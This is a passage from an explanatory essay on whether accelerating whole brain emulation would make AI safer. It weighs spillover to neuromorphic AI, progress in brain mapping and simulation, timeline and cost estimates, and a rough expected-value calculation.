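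Eth based the curve on argument rather than measurements, so the position of its low point is unknown. The generic emulations that Schons expects might be almost as safe as WBE, or they might fall near that low point. Some people disagree with Bostrom about neuromorphic AI. Zanichelli and colleagues list, among the motives for emulation research, the hope that AI with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values, although partial similarity is the worst case on Eth's curve. Schons began studying emulation because he hoped that putting human thought and behaviour directly into AI would make it safer, but he is now less certain.

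One recent critic, writing online, believes that spillover makes WBE research harmful by default. Some parts of the brain are much easier to study than others, so researchers will understand the easier parts long before they can emulate a whole person. AI developers will use any partial results that are powerful, and if the results are weak, the project is still far from WBE. The critic therefore considers it quite bad to solve between 5% and 95% of the problems of emulation, which is where a project is most likely to end up.

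The critic considers two ways around the problem. A single secret project might withhold its partial results until it finished, but the critic doubts that such a large project could avoid leaks. Researchers might also use machine learning to train a substitute for each brain mechanism they didn't understand, judging the substitutes by whether the whole system worked. The critic objects that it is easier to find something that works than something that works as a human brain does. The machine might act like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge as its inhuman learning methods took effect.

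This argument is weakest in assuming that partial knowledge of the brain would greatly help AI developers. The critic concedes that ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon. The LessWrong memo's estimate of about a day for $100 million implies that neuroscience now contributes little to AI progress. Even so, the expected harm could be serious if brain research has a small chance of revealing a much better learning method.

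Spillover also varies between projects. Wei Dai suspected in 2012 that some parts of WBE research would help neuromorphic AI less than others. The critic has some sympathy for the view that connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, is one of the less helpful parts, because it can be done without working out how the brain learns.

Eth proposes another candidate, the nanoscale probes he thinks WBE needs. Neuromorphic AI might succeed without them. The probes would also speed up neuromorphic AI relative to de novo AI, but Eth expects WBE and neuromorphic AI to arrive fairly close together because they have so much in common. If so, a given speedup would more often put WBE ahead of neuromorphic AI than neuromorphic AI ahead of de novo AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that probes moved 4 percentage points from neuromorphic AI to WBE and 1 point from de novo AI to neuromorphic AI. Neuromorphic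 AI would become 3 points less likely to come first, and the overall chance of a good outcome would rise by about 0.9 points, using the earlier values of *W*, *N* and *D*.

Eth's conclusion doesn't hold if the two brain-based pathways aren't close together in time. Researchers might learn useful principles from studying flies and mice many years before anyone could scan and simulate a human brain.

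### How close is brain emulation?

Since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, researchers have made large advances in recording brain activity, mapping the brain's wiring and running simulations, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe major gaps in each.

Recording is the hardest to scale. Optical methods can now follow about a million neurons in the outer layer of a mouse's brain, and nearly all the neurons in a young zebrafish. But no method has captured the individual signals of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. According to Schons, the best recordings of the worm *C. elegans* cover about half of its roughly 300 neurons while it is held still, and less than a third while it moves freely.

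Mapping has improved faster. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to around $100 in recent zebrafish projects. A tracing program from Google cuts the human correction work by a factor of about 80. Schons thinks that this and other recent advances make it possible to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He extrapolates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices.

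A brain map doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds or how its connections change with experience. Zanichelli and colleagues expect researchers to map ever larger brains while recordings from individual cells in those brains remain limited. Researchers will therefore need a way to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably. They also don't know which biological details an emulation needs.

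Existing brain simulations leave out a great deal. In 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the wiring of all 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain to reproduce its response to sugar. Schons calls this impressive but notes that most of the virtual brain was silenced, and that the model couldn't fly, socialise or learn. The same year, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 processors to simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. They simulated about five minutes of activity, at 1/120 of real speed. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan with a resolution a million times coarser than the size of a cell, and gave each neuron 5 to 10 times fewer connections than a real one.

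Schons thinks a good emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he optimistically estimates that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years.

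### What this means for the order of arrival

De novo AI has advanced much faster, as the 2025 Olympiad result illustrates. According to the LessWrong memo, AGI will probably arrive within 5 to 10 years, which would be well before Schons's most optimistic date for a human emulation.

This gap isn't certain. In the 2023 survey of machine-learning authors, the estimated date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, about when Schons hopes for the first human emulation. But the survey came before the AI progress of the next two years, and Schons's date assumes that earlier projects succeed. The evidence from both fields makes it less likely that WBE will come first and more likely that de novo AI will. It is less informative about neuromorphic AI. Detailed data on small brains might reveal useful principles, but researchers' uncertainty about which details matter is an obstacle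 for this pathway too.

The main effect on the decision rule is to make ε small, because speeding up one pathway can rarely change which arrives first when their timing isn't close. The evidence probably lowers *s* as well, since results from flies, fish and mice could help neuromorphic AI for decades before anyone emulated a person. *Superintelligence 27* includes close timing between emulation and AI among the conditions that favour promoting emulation, but current forecasts mostly don't place the two close together.

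The Foresight Institute (2023) still thought the strategy worth examining when it planned a workshop on emulation. It listed three conditions: that AGI isn't extremely close, that a concerted effort could speed up WBE significantly, and that doing so wouldn't create other risks. Money alone may not be enough to speed up WBE significantly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and a field that small would need years to train people and build laboratories. AI may help with tracing and modelling, but Schons doubts that it would speed up every step, because much of the work involves physically handling tissue.

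Emulation could still matter after AGI if governments stopped AI development before anyone built superintelligence. The LessWrong memo's rough calculation assumes a 1% chance that such a moratorium exists and emulations are useful. In that case, having emulations before the moratorium collapsed would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Spending $100 million beforehand would make emulations arrive about nine days sooner, which adds perhaps 0.3 percentage points to the chance that they arrive in time. Multiplying the three percentages gives a reduction in risk of 0.0003 percentage points, or three in a million.

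According to the memo, that spending would also make AI arrive about one day earlier. If an extra year of preparation lowers the risk by more than about 0.11 percentage points, losing that day of preparation would do more harm than the investment does good.
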